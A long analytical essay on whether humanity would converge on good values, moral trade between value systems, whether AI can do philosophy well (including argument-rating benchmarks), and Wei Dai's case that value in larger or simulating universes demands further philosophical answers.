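Even if the AI systems behave well and people reflect at length, people would still have to reach the right answers and act on them. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, August 2025) examines how likely this is if only a few kinds of future are mostly great. A narrow target isn't always hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to make something that flies.

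In the most hopeful case, most people with power come to hold an accurate view of what is good and are motivated to act on it. Forethought calls this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". These people must want to do whatever is best, even if nobody yet suspects it is best. Someone who would keep fighting poverty after learning that something else was better lacks this motive. If powerful people reliably acquired both the motive and the right beliefs, even a world dictator might bring about a mostly-great future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Forethought's essay thought so.

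People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, since these goods serve almost any purpose. The agreement may end once technology can shape minds directly, so it doesn't show that humanity is close to convergence. For example, the undifferentiated bliss that a hedonist wants may contain hardly any desires to satisfy, and so may have little value to someone who cares about satisfying desires.

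Some of the present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after strong pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Two people who start walking from the same spot will be close together after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

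Past moral progress is weaker evidence than it looks. Attitudes to slavery and to women have changed enormously, and democracy is now so widely respected that most undemocratic governments claim to be democratic. But we judge this progress by modern values, and history has trivially moved towards those. Forethought suggests several explanations that give no reason to expect more progress. Liberal values may have spread because of who happened to industrialise first or win the major wars. They may help modern economies grow, in which case they could fade when human labour loses its economic value. Or trade and the fear of war may have rewarded countries for thinking alike.

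By some standards the record is also rather poor. A total utilitarian might regret that American families became smaller. If the fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people. Factory farming did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

Much past progress also came from victims who protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, though people kill about 200 million of them every day. Nor can people who never come to exist, or digital minds whose designers made them incapable of complaint. This is the strongest objection to the argument from past progress, because it explains that progress and suggests it will stop at groups that can't speak up for themselves.

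### Better advice and greater wealth

Advanced AI could let people reflect far more than any philosopher has. Forethought imagines one person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points. AI should also remove much of the present disagreement that comes from factual mistakes and plain errors of reasoning. But future people may treat AI the way politicians treat advisers, choosing ones who share their outlook and asking them how to put it into practice. Others may not want the results of reflection at all, just as someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that after ages of ethical reflection they would spend the money differently.

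Great wealth might make people more generous, because a rich person eventually runs short of useful things to buy for themselves and could then give away most of their money even if they only weakly want to do good. Today's billionaires provide little evidence for this. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Selfish desires may also have no limit, since someone could want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Patient altruists might save more than other people and gradually come to own most of the world, but patient people with a mistaken ideology could do the same, and the main decisions may come before the savings have had time to grow.

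### The dilemma about moral truth

Forethought's main argument against convergence concerns moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If realism is true, people who reason well may discover the truth and still not act on it. The correct view would probably strike most people as very weird, and it might require things they have never wanted. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If so, a whole society could learn the truth and ignore it. If not, anyone who suspects that acting on the truth would require sacrifices has a motive not to learn it, which may be why people dislike lectures about giving to charity.

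If realism is false, people will find it easier to act on their moral views, because those views will be closer to what they already want, but they are less likely to agree with each other. On the simplest antirealist view, whatever a person prefers is better by that person's standard, and people prefer different things. A more careful view appeals to what people would prefer after ideal reflection, but then no way of reflecting is the correct one. People have to decide how far to trust their intuitions, how much weight to give a theory's simplicity, and how far to let reflection take them from their starting views.

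Even two people who both ended up wanting the greatest total happiness would still need to agree on which physical structures produce happiness most efficiently, and on which of countless possible experiences is best. Forethought compares relying on shared human preferences here to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

The argument gives more reason to doubt that people will agree than to doubt that the future will be good. If realism is true, a minority who learn the truth and care about it may be enough for a good future, if they can bargain with everyone else. If realism is false, there is no single quantity of value to capture, because each person's values set a different scale. Someone whose considered values are easy to satisfy could then get most of what they want from a common-sense utopia, while a total utilitarian in the same world got almost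 nothing.

The argument also makes human control look less important. If human preferences are too vague to lead people to the same narrow target, then either something about the world leads very different beings to the same view, or there is almost no convergence at all. Forethought finds these alternatives more plausible than the common assumption that humans would converge with one another after enough reflection but AI systems and aliens wouldn't. Keeping humans in charge, as Christiano proposes, would not secure agreement in either case.

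People might conceivably capture most of the universe's value without trying to, just as the world became rich although hardly anyone was trying to enrich it. But nobody has a self-interested reason to create happy strangers in distant galaxies, and the best experiences may be so alien that no present person could have them. Goods that people want only as a means, such as knowledge, will also be scarcer than if people wanted them for their own sake. For example, someone who buys books to be well read will own fewer than someone who wants as many as possible.

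### Trade between people with different values

Forethought thinks that if the target is narrow, moral trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future. In moral trade, people make bargains for the sake of their values, and this could work even if only a small minority held the correct view. Similarly, a multi-millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money.

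Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes everything else, the majority gets nearly all it wants and the minority gives up one of about 20 billion galaxies. Similarly, people who care about digital minds could pay those who don't to treat them well. Superintelligent AI might help by finding such bargains and making contracts that nobody can break.

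Trade achieves much less between groups that all want as many galaxies as possible. Suppose two such groups each control half the galaxies, and each group's favourite use is worthless to the other. Without a deal, each gets 50% of the value it would get if every galaxy were put to its favourite use. If filling every galaxy with some other kind of being, perhaps one that is very blissful and very wise, would give each group 70%, both would gain from doing so. If the best compromise would give each only 30%, they will do better to keep their own halves. Forethought expects good compromises between linear views to be rare, because each view's ideal is probably very specific. Groups that seem similar may even have less to offer each other. For example, a religious person may find it easier to make a deal with an environmentalist than to share a temple with someone who worships a different god.

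The outcome on a linear view therefore depends on how much its supporters own to begin with. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists are about ten times as common among people with linear preferences of any kind as among people in general. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of those with linear preferences. The others might want more shrines to themselves or a larger collection of galaxies. If trade left people with linear preferences owning nearly everything, in equal shares, the altruists would get a tenth of it. Even if every altruist held the correct linear view, the future would then score about 0.1 on that view, unless the other nine-tenths also happened to produce something valuable.

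Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over his resources. He loses if he pays, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Forethought has not studied threats closely, and few people publish on them, partly because spreading the ideas could make threats more common. Its conclusions about when trade would produce a mostly-great future depend heavily on whether people can prevent them:

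| The correct view of value | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, good and evil added jointly, evil not especially weighty | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded above, good and evil added jointly, evil very weighty | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above, good and evil added separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Linear, evil not especially weighty | Uncertain, and unlikely if rival views are hard to combine | Unlikely |
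| Linear, evil very weighty | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The table may be too optimistic about views that add up good and evil separately. On the simple formula for such views, one bad star system in 10^22 is enough to keep a future from being mostly great. Cruelty or neglect could produce that much evil even without threats.

Trade can also fail for more ordinary reasons. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the correct view. A majority might ban something that a minority values highly. It also matters when people bargain, because those who are still fairly poor may be content with comforts and leave the distant galaxies to others, whereas those who are very rich may want the galaxies for themselves.

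In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought's essay, he raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of these arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after closer analysis. This is one person's judgement, and its roughly tenfold rise suggests that it could change a lot again.

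An average of this kind is also compatible with different chances of a mostly-great future. If no future were worse than extinction, an average of 0.1 would allow at most a 20% chance of a score above 0.5, because a larger chance would push the average above 0.1. The chance could also be zero, since the average would be 0.1 if every future scored exactly 0.1.

### Whether AI will be good at philosophy

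Many of these hopes rest on AI advisers, and AI may become good at science much sooner than at philosophy. Dai thinks this is a serious danger. He argues that we have workable explicit accounts of how to do mathematics and natural science but not philosophy, so it would be surprising if the same methods of building AI worked equally well for philosophy. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is one science among others, with methods that aren't starkly different. If he is right, there is less reason to expect AI to lag in philosophy. However, developers can train an AI on mathematical problems by checking its proofs, and they have no similar check for most of ethics.

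Shah told Dai that the relevant question is whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy faster than humans would on their own. He thought AI might even narrow the gap, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room for improvement, but he called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. Dai answered that companies may neglect philosophical ability because customers pay for technical ability. In 2026, Dai and Fin Moorhouse discussed on Forethought's podcast whether philosophy will inevitably lag behind technology, and whether a good future requires philosophical agreement or only well-designed institutions.

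Some philosophers who work on AI safety expect that they can wait for AI to help. One told Dai that obedient assistants could set out every view on a question, with the objections, the replies and the objections to those replies. Human philosophers spend whole careers on a small part of that work. The same philosopher doubted that people could do the work beforehand, noting that Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle ethics in *On What Matters* and convinced very few of his colleagues.

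Dai replied that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has three replies, the tenth round alone contains 59,049 replies. People who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions, and in a fast-changing world they will be tempted to let the AI decide. The difficulty of the problems supports both sides, because it makes solving them in advance unrealistic but also makes it harder for people to tell whether the AI's answer is right.

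In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for hope is that evolution never selected our ancestors for true philosophical beliefs, yet humans seem to have acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence, and AI systems might do the same. But Bentham's Bulldog also finds it plausible that reasoning only makes beliefs more consistent, in which case an AI that starts with the wrong moral intuitions could end up consistently wrong.

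Bentham's Bulldog rates current AI systems as better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students. Systems that were merely better than the best human philosophers would probably still miss most of the expected value, since they would likely disagree as human philosophers do. Bentham's Bulldog therefore considers more deliberate methods. In one, philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, the improved systems grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can write.

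On a later episode of Forethought's podcast, Moorhouse was sceptical that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. The episode also covered the risk that people will select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. This risk is greatest if the correct view is weird, because people would then select against it.

The other method comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuition or simplicity. They would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. Bentham's Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan but admits that the habits that make a good forecaster may not lead to moral truth.

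Researchers can't grade AI models on philosophical questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether utilitarianism is true, but they can test how well the models evaluate arguments. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of written positions, rated each for qualities such as strength and correctness, and compared their ratings with those of AI models. Models that were more capable in general gave ratings closer to the researchers', which is some evidence that philosophical skill improves without special effort. But reasoning at length before answering typically didn't improve the models' ratings, although it has brought rapid progress in mathematics and coding.

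In one example, the AI model Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of a mistaken critique at 0.9 out of 1, while Cooper and colleagues gave it almost no credit. The critique addressed the argument that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. This supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The critique objected that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique, which the raters scored at or near 1, located the moral claim in the premise that all her beliefs are true.

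The overall results warrant some caution because Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well by recognising a critique's style. The AI-written critiques in the collection were disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote were almost always strong.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines three benchmarks for reasoning where experiments give no practical guidance. The enlarged collection of arguments now contains 1,461, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings of the arguments and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The benchmark's creators estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85, because the experts don't fully agree with one another. A model that reached 85 would judge arguments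 much as these experts do, and might share their mistakes.

Another benchmark in the index tests decision theory with 537 multiple-choice questions. Epoch AI reports accuracy only on the 407 that have objectively correct answers. The other 130 measure a model's attitudes on disputed matters. A planner choosing a decision theory for the whole future would need to answer questions like these.

The first *AI Philosophy Competition* is a more open-ended test, inviting essays written mainly by AI on any philosophical topic. The judges include the philosophers David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, describes the judges as good but notes that they lean towards technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. The competition has not yet produced a winner.

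## Why value from larger universes would demand more philosophy

All the plans so far concern the galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai is more interested in universes that are larger or richer than ours, meaning that they could support far more computation or life. The essay is informal, but its argument has roughly these steps:

1. There may well be universes with far more resources than ours.
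2. Some of what happens in them may depend on what our descendants decide.
3. If so, influencing those universes well could be worth much more than the best use of every galaxy within our reach.
4. To influence them well, our descendants would have to answer several philosophical questions that a plan for our own galaxies can leave open. Experiments can't correct their answers, and one mistake could waste most of the value.
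5. Present understanding is therefore less likely to be enough for larger universes than for ours.

Dai imagines a superintelligence descended from us that would first work out whether trying to influence other universes was a good idea. It would then use a fraction of our universe's resources to look for larger universes and for ways to affect them. He doesn't suggest that anyone should try this today.

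### A universe made of mathematics

The larger universes come from a hypothesis in physics. In *The Mathematical Universe*, Tegmark (2007) starts by assuming that there is an external reality completely independent of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or future supercomputers that lack our concepts, so it couldn't rely on words like "particle", which Tegmark calls "baggage".

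Without baggage, only abstract items and the relations between them remain, which is what mathematicians call a structure. For example, two even numbers or two odd numbers add up to an even number, while one of each adds up to an odd number. Arithmetic on a clock with only the numbers 0 and 1 has the same structure, with the labels 0 and 1 in place of "even" and "odd". Tegmark argues that if our universe matches some mathematical structure exactly, then it is that structure.

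The physicist John Wheeler asked why the world obeys these equations and not others. Tegmark answers that every mathematical structure exists physically, so our equations aren't special. He thinks any structure that contains observers will seem real to them. He calls the collection of all these structures the Level IV multiverse. The three lower levels are distant regions of our own space, regions where the constants of physics differ, and the branches of quantum mechanics.

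If every mathematical structure exists, so do simulations of our universe. A computer's memory can be treated as one very large whole number, and a program is a rule that turns each such number into the next, so programs are mathematical structures too. Tegmark also thinks a short program could plausibly simulate our universe, because simple laws and a simple starting state may determine everything else. Some universes in his multiverse would contain computers far more powerful than our physics allows, and some of those computers would be running that program. Dai adds that a very large universe might contain a process that simulates ours without anyone having intended it.

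Each step is open to dispute. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) accepts that all pure mathematical structures exist and that the physical world would have the structure of one of them, but denies that the world must itself be a mathematical structure. A chessboard, for example, has eight rows but is not the number eight. If this is right, a structure can exist in mathematics without any physical world having it, and we can't infer that any computer is running us. Tegmark replies that anything a world had besides its structure would make no observable difference. *The sounds of science* (2024) says the Level IV multiverse may inspire and entertain but is "far removed from normal science".

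However, Dai needs much less than Tegmark claims. It would be enough if one much richer universe contained a simulation of ours.

### The simulation argument

The best-known reason for thinking that we live in a simulation comes from *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003), and it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the nature of mathematics. Bostrom supposes that technologically mature civilisations could run detailed simulations of their ancestors. He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second, enough for at least a million such simulations every second.

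Suppose a fraction *p* of civilisations like ours reach maturity, a fraction *q* of those want to run ancestor simulations, and each one that does runs *N* of them on average. The share of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

*pqN* / (*pqN* + 1).

If 10% of civilisations reach maturity, 1% of those are interested in running ancestor simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million, then *pqN* is 1,000 and the share is 99.9%. Because *N* could be enormous, the share is close to 1 unless *p* or *q* is close to 0. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach maturity, almost no mature ones run ancestor simulations, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. He thought it sensible to divide our confidence roughly evenly among them.

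Dai points out that the simulators in this argument are presumably later people in a universe much like ours, and that Bostrom doesn't seem to consider richer universes as a source of great value. But Bostrom doesn't rule them out. He said in 2003 that the simulators' physics might not resemble ours, and in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that it might allow vastly more powerful computers. He concentrates on ancestor simulations because the method is more solid when used to compare people with similar experiences.

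The two arguments also use simulations differently. Bostrom asks what share of people like us live in simulations to work out where we probably are. Dai can allow that most people like us live outside simulations, as long as some are simulated in a very rich universe and our decisions have consequences there. As a reader who reviewed Dai's essay put it, the question is which agents you are making choices on behalf of. Bostrom's practical conclusions are also much more modest. He recommends that, if we live in a simulation, we brush our teeth, get enough sleep and be kind to people and animals.

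### How our decisions could matter elsewhere

The simplest possibility is that the simulators let us out. Dai suggests they might bring simulated people into their own universe for moral reasons, or because they want someone to talk to or play with. Our descendants might also find a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it. Bostrom advises against trying to hack the simulation. He compares it to banging two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion, which would be foolish, especially if it could work.

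In all these cases, our actions affect the larger universe through ordinary cause and effect, though in an unusual way. They change what happens inside a computer there, which has further effects in that universe.

Events in a larger universe might also depend on us without anyone simulating us step by step. Dai thinks superintelligent beings may be able to reason out what we will decide, as a mathematician can find the last digit of an enormous power without calculating the whole number. He also imagines universes with a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any computer program will ever stop. If its owners asked about a program that stops only if we make a certain decision, their next action could depend on our decision. Tegmark suspects that only structures defined by computations that are sure to finish exist, which would rule out halting oracles but not very large computers.

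### Four further questions

Dai lists several possible mistakes, including never noticing that we could affect larger universes, miscalculating what doing so would be worth, and not knowing how to value what we find there. Avoiding them would require answering at least four questions.

One question is whether larger universes exist in a sense that matters. A total utilitarian planning only for our own galaxies can ignore this, because a happy life here adds the same amount of value whatever exists elsewhere. Experiments are unlikely to settle the question. Tegmark says his hypothesis that the world is a mathematical structure is testable, because it predicts that physicists will keep finding mathematical regularities in nature. But people who think the world merely has a mathematical structure would expect the same regularities. Bostrom notes that simulators could announce themselves in a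 pop-up window. If they preferred to stay hidden, though, they could fake the readings on our instruments or edit our memories.

Some philosophers try to learn about the size of reality from the fact that they exist. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, asks us to imagine waking up alone in a white room. A message on the wall says that God tossed a fair coin and created one person in such a room if it landed heads, or a million if it landed tails. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains credibility in proportion to the number of people it places in your situation, so the probability of heads is about one in a million. Its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, leaves the probability at one half. Carlsmith prefers the self-indication assumption, although a simple application of it leads to certainty that the universe is infinite. People who disagree about which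 assumption is right will therefore disagree about the size of reality, even if they have made the same observations.

If every structure exists, we also need to know how much weight to give each one, since the same choice will turn out well in some universes and badly in others. Tegmark considers a similar problem about what observers should expect to see. One solution is to give a structure the weight 2^−*n* if describing it takes *n* binary digits, so a description ten digits longer reduces the weight about a thousandfold. But the length depends on the language used, and he knows of no obvious choice of language.

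We would also need to know whether our choices control anything in these universes. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, while evidential decision theory recommends the act we would be most pleased to learn we had chosen. Suppose a computer in a larger universe has already predicted whether our civilisation will be generous, and has created a paradise worth 100 units if it predicted that we will. Generosity costs us 1 unit, and the prediction is right 90% of the time whatever we choose. If we are generous, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 units, and if we aren't, it is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends generosity. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because the paradise either exists already or doesn't, and generosity costs 1 unit in both cases.

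This dispute rarely affects plans for our own galaxies, because building a good world here both causes something good and is good news. It also matters less if simulators might let us out, since that involves ordinary causes. But observing many civilisations in the generosity example wouldn't settle the dispute. Supporters of both theories would expect generous civilisations to be matched with paradises much more often than selfish ones are, though a causal decision theorist would add that each paradise would have existed anyway.

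Carlsmith thinks that even someone who doubts evidential decision theory might have to give it great weight, because in a big enough universe our choices would be evidence about what happens to far more beings than they could causally affect. He notes that this depends on how we compare the stakes under evidential and causal decision theory, which is another unsettled philosophical question.

A third question is how to value unfamiliar things. People describe what they care about in terms that suit the world they know, and a new understanding of the world can leave it unclear what those terms refer to. This is the ontological-shift problem (an ontology is an account of what exists). Someone who wants people to have long lives might discover a universe with no single direction of time, where it isn't clear what "long" means. Someone who wants each person to be free might find beings that merge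 and divide thousands of times a second, so it isn't clear what counts as a person. Scientists could learn everything about how such beings work and still not know whether it is good that they exist. Planners for our universe can mostly avoid the problem by creating beings like us, though they may miss better kinds of beings.

Finally, our descendants would need a way to calculate the stakes. The total value in our universe is probably finite, but a larger universe may be infinite, and then the total can depend on how we add it up. Suppose infinitely many people have a wellbeing of 2 and infinitely many have a wellbeing of −1. We could count everyone in groups of one happy person and one unhappy person, in which case each group adds 1 and the total grows without limit. But we could also count everyone in groups of one happy person and three unhappy people, and then each group subtracts 1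 and the total falls without limit.

Carlsmith argues that several attractive principles for ranking infinite worlds contradict one another, and that choosing between gambles on such worlds is harder still. Counting people in order of their position in space and time makes the ranking somewhat less arbitrary, but it also makes the ranking depend on those positions, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that when and where someone lives is morally irrelevant. No observation can show which ranking is right, because people who disagree about the ranking may agree about how well everyone's life is going. Dai is unsure whether pursuing value from larger universes is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward dominates a decision.

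### What the extra questions do to the odds

To illustrate how much these questions could matter, suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that present understanding is enough to capture most of the value in our universe. Suppose also that capturing most of the value in larger universes requires correct answers to the four further questions, and that we have a 70% chance of answering each one correctly. If these probabilities are independent, the chance of getting everything right is 0.5 × 0.7^4, or about 12%.

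This treats the answers as independent, but they are probably correlated, like the factors that make a future good. Suppose half of all civilisations are good at philosophy and have a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, while the other half have a 50% chance, so the average is still 70%. If the civilisations that are good at philosophy are also the ones that understand enough to succeed in their own universe, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.9^4, or about 33%. However strongly the answers are correlated, the chance can't exceed 50%, because success in their own universe is one of the requirements and only half of civilisations meet it.

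The calculation also assumes that any single error loses most of the value. If one error left 60% of the value and two left 36%, a civilisation could make one error and still capture most of it. The chance of making at most one error in four is 0.7^4 + 4 × 0.3 × 0.7^3, or about 65%, which again gives about 33% overall. Some errors are probably worse than others. For example, people who never realise that they could affect other universes will gain nothing from them except by luck, while people who overestimate the stakes by a factor of two may still choose the right action.

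A civilisation might not need to succeed at home, either. It could waste its own galaxies and still come into contact with simulators who know how to use theirs. Its chance would then depend only on the four further questions. At 70% each, that chance is 24%, but at 90% each it is 66%, higher than the 50% chance at home. Dai's comparison therefore holds only if the further questions are hard or must be answered in addition to the old ones. Usually both sets would need answers, because anyone who chooses what a larger universe should contain also needs to know what is good.

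None of this supports the original 50%. If there were only a 1% chance that present understanding is enough for our universe, applying the four questions would reduce that to about 0.24%, and Dai's comparison would still hold. Even if he is right that present understanding is less likely to be enough for larger universes, it may still not be enough for ours.

### Success at home and failure elsewhere

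Suppose our descendants build the Fun Theory simulation and fill every galaxy with people who learn, love and enjoy themselves, and that no better use of those galaxies is possible. If our descendants could also have gained 999 times as much value in larger universes but never tried, they would have captured only 0.1% of the available value, and the people in the simulation would have no reason to notice the loss.

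Ending suffering could fall short in the same way. If our universe would otherwise contain 100 units of suffering, and we could also prevent 9,900 units in a universe that simulates ours, then a plan that only ends suffering here would prevent 1% of what we could have prevented. This possibility also weakens the case for extinction on the strict view that only suffering matters, because extinction would remove the people who might have persuaded simulators to stop creating miserable worlds.

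Neither plan has to rule out the larger project. If value scales linearly with resources, a civilisation that reserved 1% of its stars for Dai's search would lose at most about 1% of the value in our universe. But planners who are sure they already know enough might permanently commit every galaxy before anyone has investigated further.

### Whether the questions can wait

One reply is that the extra questions can wait until our own universe is secure. Waiting would lose only a small share of galaxies, and later generations should be better at philosophy. Carlsmith calls a similar position "wisdom longtermism", which values the future partly for the wisdom it may bring and not only for its people's welfare. The reviewer of Dai's essay likewise thought that people with twenty-first-century brains shouldn't try to affect other universes on a large scale. Dai mostly agrees, since he wants people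 to reach a position where they can work out the right thing to do. But this reply doesn't help a plan that fixes everything today, and waiting works only if our descendants don't get stuck before they become wise enough.

Others may prefer to ignore larger universes because the reasoning has become too strange. Ajeya Cotra compares following philosophical arguments wherever they lead to riding a train to "crazy town", a metaphor Carlsmith discusses. Someone who wants to fill billions of galaxies with happy people has already followed such arguments a long way, and has no obvious reason to stop just before they reach larger universes. Carlsmith recommends exploring where the arguments lead while being slow to base important decisions on them.

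But some of these questions already affect how good our own future can be. Carlsmith points out that if we live in a simulation, the wiser descendants we are counting on may never exist. Bostrom thinks simulators might step in when a civilisation starts to use excessive computing power, or end the simulation soon afterwards. A universe-wide Fun Theory simulation would use more computing power than almost anything else we could do. Distant galaxies may also not be there for us to use. Bostrom suggests that simulators could save effort by representing faraway objects in just enough detail to look real through our telescopes. He also thinks such considerations may be relevant to how people should create superintelligence, which we can't leave for a wiser age to decide.

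Tegmark's hypothesis raises a different problem for the same plan. If every mathematical structure exists, the Fun Theory universe and its inhabitants already exist. Tegmark asks whether running a simulated universe on a computer makes it exist "more". He thinks a complete description of our universe, including all its quantum branches, would probably fit on a memory stick, and that it would be absurd if the stick's existence affected whether that universe is real. If running a simulation doesn't affect what is real either, building one adds nothing to the value of reality, however happy its inhabitants are.

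A planner who cares only about our galaxies may therefore need to answer some of the further questions too. Suppose the original estimate of 50% overlooked two of them. The chance that present understanding is enough for our universe is then 0.5 × 0.7^2, or about 25%, while the chance for larger universes is still 12%. The gap is smaller than Dai suggested only because capturing the value in our universe is harder than the original estimate implied.

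## How much larger universes should count

If a richer universe were worth only slightly more than ours, our descendants could ignore it without losing much. Dai and Christiano argued about this in the comments on Dai's essay. Dai thought larger universes could be worth several orders of magnitude more than ours. Christiano could easily imagine them being worth modestly more, but found "orders of magnitude" implausible.

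Even a modest factor would matter to someone who wants most of the value there is. If a larger universe offers *m* times as much value as ours, a plan that makes perfect use of our galaxies and does nothing else captures 1/(1 + *m*) of the total, or about 17% if *m* is 5 and about 1% if *m* is 100.

A larger factor *m* also makes a search for influence worthwhile at a lower chance of success. A search that uses 1% of our galaxies is worthwhile on average if its chance of success times *m* is more than 1%. The chance must exceed 0.2% if *m* is 5, but only 0.01% if *m* is 100. Christiano thought many of Dai's ways of influencing other universes looked very unlikely to work, so he assumed Dai had in mind a factor much larger than 5.

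### A universe with room for 10^(10^120) operations

Dai offered a thought experiment in which our universe is equally likely to support 10^120 or 10^(10^120) computing operations, and nobody can affect any other universe. Even the smaller number is enough for about 3 × 10^93 lives of a hundred years each, if a human brain performs 10^17 operations per second, as Bostrom assumed. The larger number is a 1 followed by 10^120 zeros, and dividing it by the smaller one removes only 120 of them.

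Dai guessed that more than 80% of the part of him that cares about astronomical waste would value the larger universe at least 100 times as much as the smaller one and bet accordingly. Someone who values it exactly 100 times as much would accept losing 10% of our resources if the universe is small in exchange for an extra 0.1% if it is large. Christiano said his own figure might be 50% or 60% instead of 80%.

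On most views on which value has no limit, the larger universe is more than 100 times as valuable as the smaller one. If value is proportional to the number of operations, the factor is inconceivably larger than 100. If value grows only with the logarithm of that number, the comparison is between 120 and 10^120, so the larger universe is still about 8 × 10^117 times as valuable. The factor drops below 100 only if value grows with the logarithm of the logarithm, which makes it about 58.

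On a view with an upper limit, by contrast, the factor is below 100 if 10^120 operations achieve more than 1% of the limit. Much of the disagreement between the 80% and 50–60% figures therefore seems to be about whether our concern levels off before our universe's resources run out.

The thought experiment favors larger universes in one respect, because it assumes our descendants would get everything in the larger universe. Simulated people who gained some influence over a richer universe would probably have to share it with whoever already lived there.

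### The two-envelope problem

Christiano suspected that Dai's high ratio came from mishandling the two-envelope problem. In the original puzzle, one sealed envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. If yours contains *x*, the other seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2, which averages 1.25*x*, so you should apparently swap. But the same reasoning would apply if you had picked the other envelope.

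Something similar happens when people average over moral theories. Suppose you have 90% credence in a theory on which a larger universe matters 1,000 times as much as ours, and 10% credence in a theory on which the two universes matter equally. To take an average, you first have to decide what the two theories agree about.

| Assumed to be the same on both theories | Average value of our universe | Average value of the larger universe | Ratio |
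|---|---|---|---|
| Our universe is worth 1 | 1 | 900.1 | about 900 |
| The larger universe is worth 1 | 0.1009 | 1 | about 10 |
| The two together are worth 1 | 0.051 | 0.949 | about 19 |

Christiano objected that someone with 10% credence in a theory on which the universes matter equally shouldn't end up with a ratio of 100. The second row supports his objection. That theory alone contributes 0.1 to our universe's average, so the ratio can't exceed 10, even if the larger universe matters a trillion times more on the other theory.

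But a small credence in the factor of 1,000 can just as easily dominate the result of the first row's method. With 10% credence in that factor and 90% in equality, the method still gives a ratio of about 101. Neither theory determines which unit to use, the same difficulty of finding a common scale that arose for views with and without a limit on value. Christiano's objection therefore shows that Dai's ratio doesn't follow from his credences alone, but not that the ratio is too high. A convinced total utilitarian doesn't face this problem, because one theory measures both universes in the same units of wellbeing.

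Christiano remarked that a ratio of only 5 would make little difference to the value of Dai's proposals, and Dai replied that he didn't understand where the 5 came from. The second method may also explain this figure. If you have 80% credence in theories on which the larger universe is vastly more valuable, and 20% in theories on which the two are equal, fixing the larger universe's value at 1 gives a ratio of almost exactly 1/0.2, or 5. With Christiano's credence of 50% or 60% in the first group of theories, the ratio would be 2 or 2.5.

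### Spreading a fixed amount of concern

Christiano's doubts were mostly about views that don't simply count people. He thought a version of utilitarianism with an upper limit on the number of people was "kind of wacky" and probably not what makes people care about astronomical waste. A more serious alternative is a "caring measure", which spreads a fixed total of concern over places or universes. Each place contributes its value, multiplied by its share of the concern, to the total. Because the shares add up to 1, even an infinite world can have finite value, as long as no place is infinitely good or bad.

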